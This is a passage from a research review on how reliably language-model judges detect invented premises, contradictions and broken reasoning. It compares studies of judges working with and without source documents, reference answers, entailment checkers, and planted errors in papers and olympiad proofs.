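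When researchers do use the verdict, misses probably explain more of the gap than errors the judge noticed and excused. The best counts come from Ejaz and colleagues. Across their six configurations, the judge had noticed the error in 20% to 62% of wrong acceptances, and the share was below half in five of the six. Better scoring rules might recover roughly a fifth to a half of the errors that a typical judge passes, but with some extra false alarms. This estimate could be far off for long arguments, because nobody has made the same count on memos or essays.

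Both of these causes can occur when a judge uses a long rubric. Claude Haiku 5.5 excused a problem that it had described, while GPT-OSS-120B no longer described the advice about driving as a problem. The studies of long rubrics don't show what share of real errors a judge would recover by checking one criterion at a time.

To measure how often a particular judge misses errors and how often it notices them but leaves them out of the score, a developer can collect 50 bad outputs that the judge passed and read its explanations. If most of the explanations mention the error, the rubric or the pass mark needs to change.

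## Can a grader recognise an invented premise without the source?

The judge that graded the speed-limit memo could not have told from the text alone that the trial was invented, because a memo about a real trial could have used the same words. Suppose a grader reads many premises like this one, some true and some false, and neither the wording nor the grader's own knowledge helps to tell them apart. If it flags 30% of them, it will flag about 30% of the false ones and 30% of the true ones, giving a recall of 0.30, a specificity of 0.70 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50. If it flags 80%, recall rises to 0.80 and specificity falls to 0.20, so balanced accuracy is still 0.50. A stricter prompt therefore catches more false premises only by wrongly flagging more true ones.

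To score above 0.50, a grader needs clues in the wording, knowledge from its training, or access to the source. A judge model may well recognise that a supposedly famous national trial is invented, but it's unlikely to recognise an invented trial in a small town.

### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested this directly in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They gave the same judge the same output and instructions twice, once with the material the output had to respect and once without it.

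In one case, someone wanted to know how much it typically costs to build another storey onto a house. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found no error in any of three runs. The reply looked fine because caution is usually right when information is missing. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

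The study used seven public datasets.

| Dataset | What the judge checked | Source |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Answers and summaries written from supplied material | The supplied material |
| LLM-AggreFact | Single claims from 11 collections | The document behind each claim |
| FRANK | News summaries | The article |
| HaluEval | Answers, dialogue replies and summaries | The supporting text |
| WMT-MQM | Translations | The original sentence |
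| IFEval | Responses to detailed instructions | The instructions |
| GSM8K | Solutions to arithmetic problems | The problem |

Each dataset came with labelled errors, an answer key or a checking program, so Kumar and colleagues did not have to decide what counted as an error. Most experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. On RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact they also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

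On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Gemini wrongly flagged 43% of the supported claims without the document and 15% with it. Combined with its balanced accuracy, these rates imply that the share of unsupported claims it caught rose from about 58% to 74%.

A better, more expensive judge did not make up for a missing source. On RAGTruth, Opus 4.8 had an F1 of 0.217 without the source, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.336 with it. Opus 4.8 did much better with the source, reaching 0.476.

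On RAGTruth, judges without the source tended to flag too much, rather than pass almost everything as the house example might suggest. In answers that contained no errors, they flagged 73% to 80% of the text without the source and 25% to 57% with it. The prompt asked for errors and listed the kinds to look for, and a complaint counted if it was raised in any of three runs. Both probably encouraged false alarms.

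The number of extra errors the source revealed is less certain. In a larger RAGTruth sample with 562 marked errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 366 without the source and 514 with it, based on a small language model's matching of its complaints to the errors. Another method, which checked only for overlap with the quoted text, gave 95% without the source and 92% with it. That method credits a judge for quoting a faulty passage even if the complaint is about something else, so it overstates how many errors a judge finds when the judge quotes nearly everything. No person checked the matches.

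Checking the answers for internal contradictions did not make up for the missing source either. When Kumar and colleagues added a contradiction detector to the judge that could not see the source, the judge's recall fell from 65% to 30%, though it also raised far fewer false alarms. The answers were internally consistent even though they contradicted their sources.

Giving the judge the source did not always help. On HaluEval's summaries of long documents, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge couldn't use so much text well. On translations out of English, the source lowered recall by 7 to 11 points.

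All three authors work at Hosho, a company, and nobody outside it has confirmed the results. But they wrote down 83 testable predictions in advance and reported how each turned out. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the target and 50 went in the predicted direction. The dated records are in a private repository, so outsiders can't verify them, and some of the data existed before the first prediction. The team derived some numerical predictions from cybernetics, the study of how machines and organisms regulate themselves, and most of these failed. The advantage of seeing the source is better supported than the theory, because it appeared with all three judges and in all eleven collections of LLM-AggreFact.

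### How far a judge's own knowledge goes

These datasets may understate the value of a judge's knowledge. LLM-AggreFact's labels record whether a particular document supports a claim, and even a very knowledgeable judge can't be sure of that without the document. Knowledge should help more when the question is whether a claim is true. *No Free Labels* (2025) supports this, finding that judges without a correct reference answer agreed well with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves.

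A stronger and newer judge did fairly well without a source in a November 2026 test. For *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells and computed the answers from 45,441 records of tested devices. Some questions asked for a figure from a single paper, and others for a median or a trend across many papers. Six systems built on the small model Qwen3-14B answered every question, and about 80% of their answers were wrong.

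| Judge | Material supplied | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved passages | 8.9% | 33.2% | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 10.3% | 16.6% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved passages | 30.1% | 40.9% | 0.23 |
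| Qwen3-14B | Question and answer only | 45.7% | 41.1% | 0.09 |

Given only the question and answer, Opus 5.5 had a balanced accuracy of about 0.79, far above chance, while Qwen3-14B had about 0.57. A strong judge can therefore recognise many wrong answers from their content alone, at least when weak systems wrote them.

How well Opus 5.5 detected wrong answers without a reference depended heavily on which system had written them. It accepted 46.6% of the wrong answers from the most accurate system, which queried the database of devices, but only 6% to 11% of those from systems that searched the text of papers. When Opus 5.5 could also read the database queries and their results, it still accepted 26% of the database system's wrong answers. It caught some faults this way, such as a query that calculated a mean where the question asked for a median. An invented trial with a precise result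 is probably more like the database answers, because it is specific and nothing about it looks wrong.

The retrieved passages made almost no difference to Opus 5.5, which seems to conflict with Kumar and colleagues' results. This is probably because the passages often lacked the evidence needed to judge the answer. Each question came with at most eight passages, too few to establish a median across hundreds of papers. Likewise, if the memo claimed that lower limits cut deaths by 40% on average, reports from two or three towns would not be enough to check the claim. Even on questions about a single paper, Opus 5.5 accepted 30% of wrong answers with the passages and 35% without them. A paper may report one efficiency for its best cell and others for comparison cells, so a passage can contain the figure in an answer without showing which cell the figure describes.

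Opus 5.5's near-perfect result when given the correct answer shows mainly that it can compare two figures, and someone still has to work out the correct figure.

Other studies have found that judges without references are too generous. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to credit wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, though the effect was usually smaller. On a sample, the new verdicts generally agreed with human judgments. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before using it without them. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges that scored one response at a time gave most responses marks near the top of the scale, because most seem strong in isolation.

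The leniency in these studies and the false alarms on RAGTruth may have the same cause. A judge that can't tell true claims from false ones has to default to accepting or rejecting them, and the prompt can determine which. The judge will tend to pass answers if told to rate them and to find fault if told to list errors.

A judge model's background knowledge can also cause errors. On HaluEval's factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when given the answer alone and 54% when also given the question. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and reject anything different. The two prompts also differed in wording, so this explanation is uncertain.

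### When a reference answer helps

Many pipelines already have a reference answer, which a grader might be able to use in place of the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this on news summaries, using a human-written summary of each article as the reference, and on factual questions with one correct answer. The table gives the judge's balanced accuracy.

| Material supplied | News summaries | Factual questions |
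|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.90 |

For news summaries, giving the judge a correct reference summary as well as the article raised the share of accurate sentences it wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. Good summaries of the same article can include different facts, so if a summary mentions a fact that the reference leaves out, the judge may call it unsupported even though it is in the article. Kumar and colleagues think the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than finding the right passage in an article, but they didn't test this.

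This problem is smaller for factual questions, because a correct answer usually repeats the reference. That overlap makes the judge's task easier, which partly explains the score of 0.919. The judge also caught slightly more false answers when given the reference (88%) than when given the supporting text (85%).

Reference answers can be incomplete even for short factual questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), people checked the facts behind answers to general-knowledge questions and found that about 30% of the answers an existing benchmark had marked wrong were factually correct. A judge given only the benchmark's accepted answers accepted about 3% of wrong answers and rejected about 20% of correct ones. A method that added facts from Wikipedia and a fixed set of grading questions rejected only 8% of correct answers, but accepted 7% of wrong ones.

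A policy memo is closer to a news summary than to a factual question. Another expert could recommend the lower limit for different reasons, and a judge using that expert's memo as a reference might flag sound premises because the memo doesn't include them. Even a correct reference doesn't make a weak judge reliable. In *CLExEval*, some of the medical judges passed wrong diagnoses even though they had the correct one.

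### How much of the source a judge needs

A judge may need only a small part of the source, provided it is the right part. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues selected the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source on average. The judge's recall was 0.927 with the full source and 0.908 with only these sentences. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, which missed the target the team had set in advance.

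They also tried several other ways of presenting the material:

- **Extra documents.** Hiding the source among up to ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.
- **The wrong source.** Replacing the source with one that belonged to another question raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with giving the judge no source.
- **Citations.** Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for each complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, with almost no loss of recall.
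- **Restating the source.** Asking the judge to restate a long document before grading a summary of it lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

These results are encouraging for long sources, such as a region's accident records, because a search could pick out a few relevant lines. However, the dataset already contained the right source. For the memo, the judge's designers would have to find records that cover the next town, and a search that returned records for a different town could make the judge perform worse than it would with no records.

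### Checking premises with an entailment model

When the source is available, the grader doesn't always have to be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues built a grader from DeBERTa, a small entailment model. They arranged its results in an entailment graph, which has a node for each requirement, each source sentence and each claim in the answer. Links record relations such as support and conflict. A program then looks for patterns that indicate an error, such as a claim that no sentence supports, and reports the evidence behind each flag.

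The graph had a recall of 0.927 on 390 RAGTruth answers, compared with 0.915 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same source, and it raised a quarter fewer false alarms than Gemini. A plain comparison of claims with source sentences, without the graph, had a recall of only 0.64. DeBERTa, used that way, gave a typical hallucinated claim a support score of 0.986 out of 1, barely below the 0.995 it gave a typical sound claim.

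The graph did poorly on HaluEval's summaries because it tended to treat paraphrased claims as unsupported. It flagged 96% of the hallucinated summaries but also 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. A memo that condenses a long report into one sentence would probably cause the same false alarms.

Other small checkers handle rewording better. On LLM-AggreFact, the graph scored 0.621, while MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, has a published score of 0.750. *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) found that specialised checkers beat every LLM judge except GPT-4 at detecting unsupported sentences in summaries of interviews and council meetings. All the graders still did poorly, and those LLM judges are now several generations old.

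### Errors in legal premises

Retrieved answers and news summaries mostly report what a source contains, but an argument also has to apply it. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025) studied this with 175 multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, each accompanied by the relevant rules and precedents.

In one question, Marla has moved from Montana to Denver for a two-year course and has no definite plan to leave. Many models reasoned that she was still domiciled in Montana because the course was short. But under the rule, living somewhere with open-ended plans counts as intending to remain indefinitely, so she is domiciled in Denver. The models' premise about her intention misstates the law, although they invented no facts about her.

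People labelled 537 premises from the reasoning of four models and found errors in 132. A grader built on GPT-4o then checked the same premises:

1. One prompt looked for any error, a second for misinterpretations and a third for irrelevant premises.
2. To find hallucinated facts, another prompt wrote questions about the premise, and a further one answered them from the supplied legal text. If an answer contradicted the premise, the grader flagged it.
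3. A final prompt combined the results into one explanation.

Mishra and colleagues counted an error as found only if the grader's category and explanation matched the human ones. The grader found 115 of the 132 errors (87%, ranging from 84% to 91% across the four models). It correctly left 361 of the 405 sound premises unflagged (89%, ranging from 86% to 94%). The text of an appendix to the paper swaps the two ranges, but the counts there show that the higher range is for the sound premises.

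This gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.88, which is high for a judge from 2024. But Mishra and colleagues developed their error categories on the same reasoning they used to test the grader, so it might do worse on new cases. They also did not run the grader without the legal text, so the study can't show how much the text contributed to its accuracy.

The result applies more to misreading than to invention, because people labelled only 8 errors as factual hallucinations and most of the rest were misinterpretations like the one about Marla. Graders that used a single prompt detected few of the hallucinations, so the team added the verification questions. Such questions could also help with the memo. To answer "When did the next town run its trial?", the grader would check the town's records and find no date.

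Not every model graded well when given the text. Mishra and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the grader and had it check the reasoning of one of the four models. Gemini found about 78% of the errors but accepted only 21% of the sound premises, so its balanced accuracy was about 0.49, no better than guessing.

### Revising on a judge's feedback

False alarms can waste a reviewer's time, and they can also cause needless revisions, because many systems have the model that wrote the text revise it automatically in response to a judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested what happens when that judge lacks the source. They compared its feedback with a simple instruction to revise, an automatic checker's report of what was wrong, and feedback from a judge that had the source. The checker, not a judge, scored most of the revisions. The table shows the results after one round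 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Feedback | Instructions: constraints met | Factual questions: correct answers | Arithmetic: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Checker's report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The instructions set 1,664 constraints in total, such as a word limit or a required format. After feedback from the judge that did not have the source, the models fixed 90 constraints but broke 331 that they had previously met. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as failures, and the models broke the other 146 while making other changes. In a smaller test with three rounds of feedback, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71% and 68%.

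The judge without the source had an unusually hard task because it saw the response but none of the instructions. In a follow-up test, the judge saw the user's basic request but not the constraints, as might happen if a company put its rules in a separate prompt. The share of constraints met still fell by 8 points.

The factual questions are closer to the memo, because the judge saw the question and lacked only the supporting text. Its feedback reduced correct answers from 77% to 73%, but simply telling the model to revise had almost the same effect. On arithmetic, the bare instruction to revise did the most damage. Only the instruction-following test therefore supports the claim that feedback from an uninformed judge is worse than a bare instruction to revise.

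Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 also lowered scores on all three tasks when the model lacked the source, though the drop in arithmetic was within the margin of error. With the source, its feedback raised scores on all three. Gemini 2.5 Flash's feedback on arithmetic did not help even when the model was given the problem, because most of its complaints were still wrong.

A judge that can't see the accident records might flag an accurate figure in the memo, and the model writing the memo might then delete it. Kumar and colleagues recommend checking automatic revisions with something outside the loop between judge and writer. In their tests a program or an answer key could usually do this, but the memo would probably need a person with access to the records.

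## Can a grader find a broken step or a contradiction in a long argument?

A grader doesn't need outside records to find the contradiction between pages one and three of the memo, or a step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. Both can be hard to find when the evidence is spread over several pages.

### Why contradictions are hard to find

A text with n claims contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of claims, so a memo with 40 claims contains 780. A program can compare them all with little computation, but its false alarms add up. If an entailment model wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of consistent pairs, it will raise about eight false alarms per sound memo on average, and almost no memo will pass. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) makes this objection to comparing claims in pairs, which becomes less practical as the text gets longer.

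Comparing pairs can also miss a contradiction completely. Suppose the speed-limit memo contains these three claims:

1. The lower limit will apply on every street with a school.
2. Mill Lane has a school.
3. Mill Lane will keep its present, higher limit.

Any two of the three claims can be true together. Claims 1 and 2 can both be true if Mill Lane gets the lower limit, claims 1 and 3 if there is no school on Mill Lane, and claims 2 and 3 if the council exempts some streets with schools. But all three can't be true, because the first two imply that Mill Lane gets the lower limit. A program that only compares pairs will miss the contradiction. Checking every group of three would catch it, but 40 claims contain 9,880 such groups.

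Larger groups can behave the same way. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that for any N of 3 or more there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. For N = 4, suppose there are four streets, three possible speed limits, and six claims, one for each pair of streets, saying that the two streets have different limits. Any five of these claims can be true together, but all six can't, because four streets would then need four different limits.

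Checking one page at a time doesn't help either. If the three claims about Mill Lane are on different pages, each page is consistent on its own even though the memo contradicts itself.

Other contradictions are hard to spot because a phrase changes its meaning. A memo might say on page one that "the scheme" will cost £50,000, and on page two that "the scheme" will halve speeding. If the cost covers only new signs, but the prediction assumes signs and cameras, no single scheme fits both sentences, even though they look compatible. To notice this, a grader has to work out what the phrase refers to each time it appears.

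### From pairs of sentences to whole documents

The method Mündler and colleagues published in 2023 compared two sentences at a time. That year, another team built ContraDoc, a dataset for testing whether models can find a contradiction in a whole document. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ContraDoc as having 449 documents with one inconsistent sentence each and 442 with none. The documents average about 38 sentences.

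Tan and colleagues used ContraDoc to test whether GPT-4o and a Llama model could identify the inconsistent sentence. A grader that reports only that a contradiction exists leaves the reader to find it, and a grader can always include the right sentence by listing every one. In their best method, the model names suspect sentences, searches the remaining text after those are deleted, and then filters the combined list.

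Reasoning models have since overtaken GPT-4o on short inputs. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested models on 380 sets of contradictory statements about the relative positions of fictional places on a map. GPT-4o recognised the contradiction in 15% of them, DeepSeek-R1 in 58% and OpenAI's o4-mini in 99%. Because every set was contradictory, a model that always reported a contradiction would have scored 100%.

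A specialised checker has since caught most inconsistencies with few false alarms. In *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), a model trained to compare reports with supplied evidence flagged 97.7% of 262 inconsistent items and 0.6% of 262 consistent ones. That task has a narrow subject and a fixed set of error types, and the checker was given the evidence to compare with each report.

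Results vary more for sets of about 30 claims. He et al. built such sets from fact-checking data and asked models to return the largest group of claims that could all be true. On sets built from small factual edits to Wikipedia, each with two to six contradictory pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 kept only 57% of the claims it should have kept, and 35% of the claims it kept should have been removed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed nearly all the conflicting claims but also 38% of those it should have kept. On sets built from another fact-checking dataset, where the conflicts were often simpler, Opus 4.6 kept 98% of the claims it should have kept and made almost no mistakes.

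He and colleagues then had the same models search for each conflict in steps:

1. Ask the judge whether the whole set is consistent.
2. If it isn't, split the set in half and ask about each half. If one half is inconsistent, continue the search there.
3. If both halves are consistent, the conflict must involve claims from both. Keep one half in view while narrowing down the other, then do the reverse.
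4. Delete a claim from each conflict and start again, until the judge finds no more.

Finding a conflict between two of 30 claims this way takes roughly 20 questions, compared with 435 to check every pair. The method also works in principle for conflicts like the one about Mill Lane. With it, Opus 4.6 kept 97% of the good claims from the Wikipedia sets, up from 57%, although it did slightly worse on the other dataset. All the planted conflicts in the Wikipedia sets were between two claims, so those results don't show how well the models handle conflicts among three or more. The search can't begin unless the judge notices in step 1 that something is wrong.

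In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions that nobody had planted in the OpenAI Model Spec, a long public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. They extracted 405 rules, which make 81,810 pairs, and sorted related rules into 32 groups of 5 to 26. A language model had to support each conflict it reported by describing a situation in which both rules apply, explaining why no response could satisfy both, and showing that nothing else in the document resolves the conflict.

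The model reported 13 conflicts, and people confirmed five of them. One is between a rule that the assistant should not change text the user didn't ask it to change and a rule that code meant for use should run without syntax errors. These seemingly unrelated rules conflict when a user asks the assistant to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. The assistant must then either leave the error in or make a change the user didn't request.

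The method's precision was 38.5%, the highest of the six methods that Xie and colleagues compared, and each confirmed conflict cost about $11 to find. Its recall is unknown because nobody has a full list of the document's contradictions. Most of its 13 reports were wrong, but the method is still practical because a person can read that many.

### Research papers with broken reasoning

Research papers are a harder test because their claims depend on each other over many pages. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested whether programs that write peer reviews react when a paper's reasoning no longer holds. They treat a paper as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support a main finding. GPT-4o-mini extracted this chain from 133 accepted papers on AI and language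 processing. It then broke the chain in up to three ways, producing a separate version of the paper each time:

- It changed the finding so that the conclusions no longer supported it, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or by removing a condition.
- It added an unsupported result to a conclusion. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the edited version also claimed a gain of 7% that the experiments had not produced.
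- It weakened or reversed a result. In one table, it changed a score for ChatGPT's consistency from 0.907 to 0.807.

Automatic reviewers may write a different review after even a trivial change to a paper. Dycke and Gurevych therefore also made control versions with four kinds of neutral edit. These edits switched sentences between active and passive voice, switched between American and British spelling, added small language mistakes, or rearranged the layout. They made 391 versions with broken reasoning and 540 controls.

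Twelve automatic reviewers then reviewed the originals and the edited versions. Some were general models with a reviewing prompt, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and others were systems built for peer review. For each edited version, Dycke and Gurevych measured how much the review's number of soundness-related comments, share of positive statements and overall score changed. If a reviewer noticed the broken reasoning, these measures should have changed more than after a neutral edit.

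None of the twelve reviewers showed a statistically significant difference between the broken and neutral versions on any of the three measures. To check that the measures could detect a reaction, the researchers created an artificial reviewer that paraphrased an existing review, added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score. Its reviews differed significantly on all three measures. Averaged over the measures, the gap was 1.7 standard deviations for the artificial reviewer and at most 0.13 for the real ones.

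This is strong evidence that these reviewers rarely reacted to the flaws, but it doesn't show that they never did. If a reviewer caught the flaw in only a few papers, the average effect could be too small to detect. Some of the edits may also not have introduced real flaws. Three researchers checked a sample of the edits and judged that 90% damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed, especially when an edit only inserted a word such as "significant".

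The test also can't distinguish between the two failures discussed earlier, missing an error and leaving it out of the score. The programs had to write a general review, which might leave out a flaw that the model would have named if asked directly. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 found more errors when asked for errors than when asked for a review.

Xi and colleagues therefore asked models to find errors directly. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 plant 713 errors in papers accepted at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims. Five models then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error. The table shows how often the planted error was among a model's top three or top ten passages.

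| Model | Found in three guesses | Found in ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

Asking directly seems to help, since GPT-5 found a fair share of the errors. However, GPT-5 is also a stronger model than those in the earlier test. If it used all ten guesses on every paper, a person would have to read about 26 passages for each planted error found. Some of the other passages may contain real mistakes that the original reviewers missed, so the true precision could be higher.

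### Olympiad proofs with planted errors

In a mathematical proof, one bad step can invalidate everything that depends on it. To build *Trojan-Bench*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, 2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should cost a known number of marks on the official 0–7 scale. This produced 48 solutions. The most common errors were logical gaps, followed by misapplied theorems and basic conceptual mistakes. The list of errors has six entries marked "none", so a few of the solutions appear to be sound.

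Two experts graded the solutions. They gave identical grades to 58% of them and were within one point on 85%. Their agreement was 0.76 by quadratic weighted kappa, the measure *GradeLegal* used for law exams.

In the Blind setting, the judges had only the problem and the solution to grade. In the Full setting, they also had a correct reference solution and the marking scheme. The table uses each judge's most frequent grade for each solution across 16 gradings. A positive error means the judge's grades were too high on average.

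| Judge | Full: kappa | Full: average error | Blind: kappa | Blind: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 0.65 | +0.10 | 0.49 | −1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | +0.63 | 0.38 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning on | 0.63 | −0.54 | 0.42 | −1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | +0.98 | 0.47 | −0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning on | 0.55 | +1.13 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning on | 0.52 | +1.23 | 0.40 | −0.13 |
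| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 | +1.35 | 0.51 | −0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 0.46 | +1.38 | 0.42 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning off | 0.45 | +1.29 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.33 | +1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.46 | −0.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 0.29 | +2.08 | 0.02 | −3.02 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.42 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.26 | +2.04 | – | – |
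| GPT-4o | 0.06 | +3.06 | 0.03 | +0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | +3.04 | 0.25 | +1.27 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.05 | +3.10 | – | – |
| Prometheus 2 8×7B | 0.04 | +2.98 | – | – |

For two other configurations, Ospanov and colleagues report only averages over single attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a kappa of 0.59 in the Full setting, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning off had 0.23 in Full and 0.07 in Blind.

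No judge matched the experts' 0.76. DeepSeek-V4-Flash came closest, reaching 0.69 in the Full setting when the team averaged its 16 grades instead of taking the most frequent one. With only 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between judges are weak evidence that one is better than another.

In the Full setting, every judge except DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded too generously, but in the Blind setting, ten of the 13 judges graded too harshly. Four judges, including GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2.5, had a higher kappa without the reference solution and marking scheme. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the marking scheme leads smaller models to award most of the points for each item because the solution appears to cover it. The test's design probably adds to this effect, since each faulty solution began as a correct one and may closely resemble the reference even where its reasoning fails.

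As with the law exams, a judge can give the right grade without finding the error, so these scores may not reflect how often it would find a broken step in an argument.

Ospanov and colleagues raised some models' scores by having the model argue for each possible grade and then repeatedly assess how fair the arguments were. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's kappa rose from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's hardly changed. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which a policy memo doesn't have.

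### An invented theorem that the judge called a wrong method

In *GTBench*, Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models made themselves. Five models tried to prove 11 graduate-level results in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Three people with long experience of grading graduate mathematics marked the proofs without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4o also judged each proof. All four graders had a correct proof for comparison.

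| Model that wrote the proofs | Correct according to GPT-4o | Correct according to the experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 27% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 0% |

With 11 problems, each proof counts for about nine percentage points, so the largest gaps amount to fewer than two proofs. GPT-4o and the experts may have accepted different GPT-5 proofs even though their totals closely match. Over all five models, GPT-4o agreed less with each expert (Cohen's kappa of 0.48 to 0.51) than the experts agreed with each other (0.57 to 0.77).

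GPT-4o also had trouble identifying what was wrong with a proof. On a problem about cycles of even length, two of the experts found that four of the models had invented or misstated a theorem their proofs needed, which is a hallucinated premise in the middle of an argument. GPT-4o rejected the same proofs but classified the error as a wrong method. Its verdicts were right, so an evaluation that only counts passes and fails would not show this mistake. But a model told to change its method might abandon a good approach, or try a new one that relies on the same false theorem.

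Length seems to have made judging harder. When Nader and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the average length of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers rose from about 4,000 words to 7,600. The share that GPT-4o accepted fell from 36% to 0%, while the share that the experts accepted fell only from 21% to 18%. The experts also reported trouble finding the main argument in these answers. GPT-4o was two years old when the study appeared, so its mistakes are weak evidence of how current models would judge the same proofs.

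### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Most recall rates for long texts come from tests with planted errors, because researchers then know what the grader should find. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025) gives some idea of how natural errors differ, using 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers reported in 353 machine-learning papers. The most common were mismatches between a figure and the text and inconsistencies within a figure. Dycke and Gurevych edited captions, tables and text but not figures, so their test can't contain some of the inconsistencies that reviewers report most. The reviewers' comments are also a biased sample, because they include only errors that someone noticed.

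How hard a planted error is to find also depends on who planted it. Ospanov and colleagues made a second set of faulty solutions with Claude Opus 4.6. On the olympiad problems in both sets, the judges' kappa averaged 0.07 higher for solutions altered by Opus 4.6 than for those altered by people. The errors in *FLAWS* also came from language models, so errors planted by experts might have been even harder to find.

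Errors that a model makes while writing may be even harder to find than planted ones. A planted error usually contradicts something nearby, because the rest of the text comes from a sound original. If someone changes a score in a table to 0.807, the discussion below it may still describe the old result. But when a model starts from a false premise, it tends to write later steps that fit, as in the QEDBench proof built on an invented property of polynomials. A judge may also accept such a premise, as the writer did, because both were trained on similar text.

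Dycke and Gurevych acknowledge that their planted errors probably differ from real ones, but argue that a reviewer that ignores flaws in a controlled test will also fail on real papers. This claim is slightly too strong, because some real flaws are much more obvious than a single altered word. None of these studies tested the same judge on planted and natural errors in the same kind of text, so we don't know how much its performance would differ between them.

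### Which results are out of date

The early results on short contradictions no longer apply to the best models. GPT-4o missed 85% of the contradictory sets of statements about places, while o4-mini missed 1% in 2025. Results that depend on GPT-4o or similar models, including the tests on ContraDoc and the judging in *GTBench*, are best read as evidence about older models.

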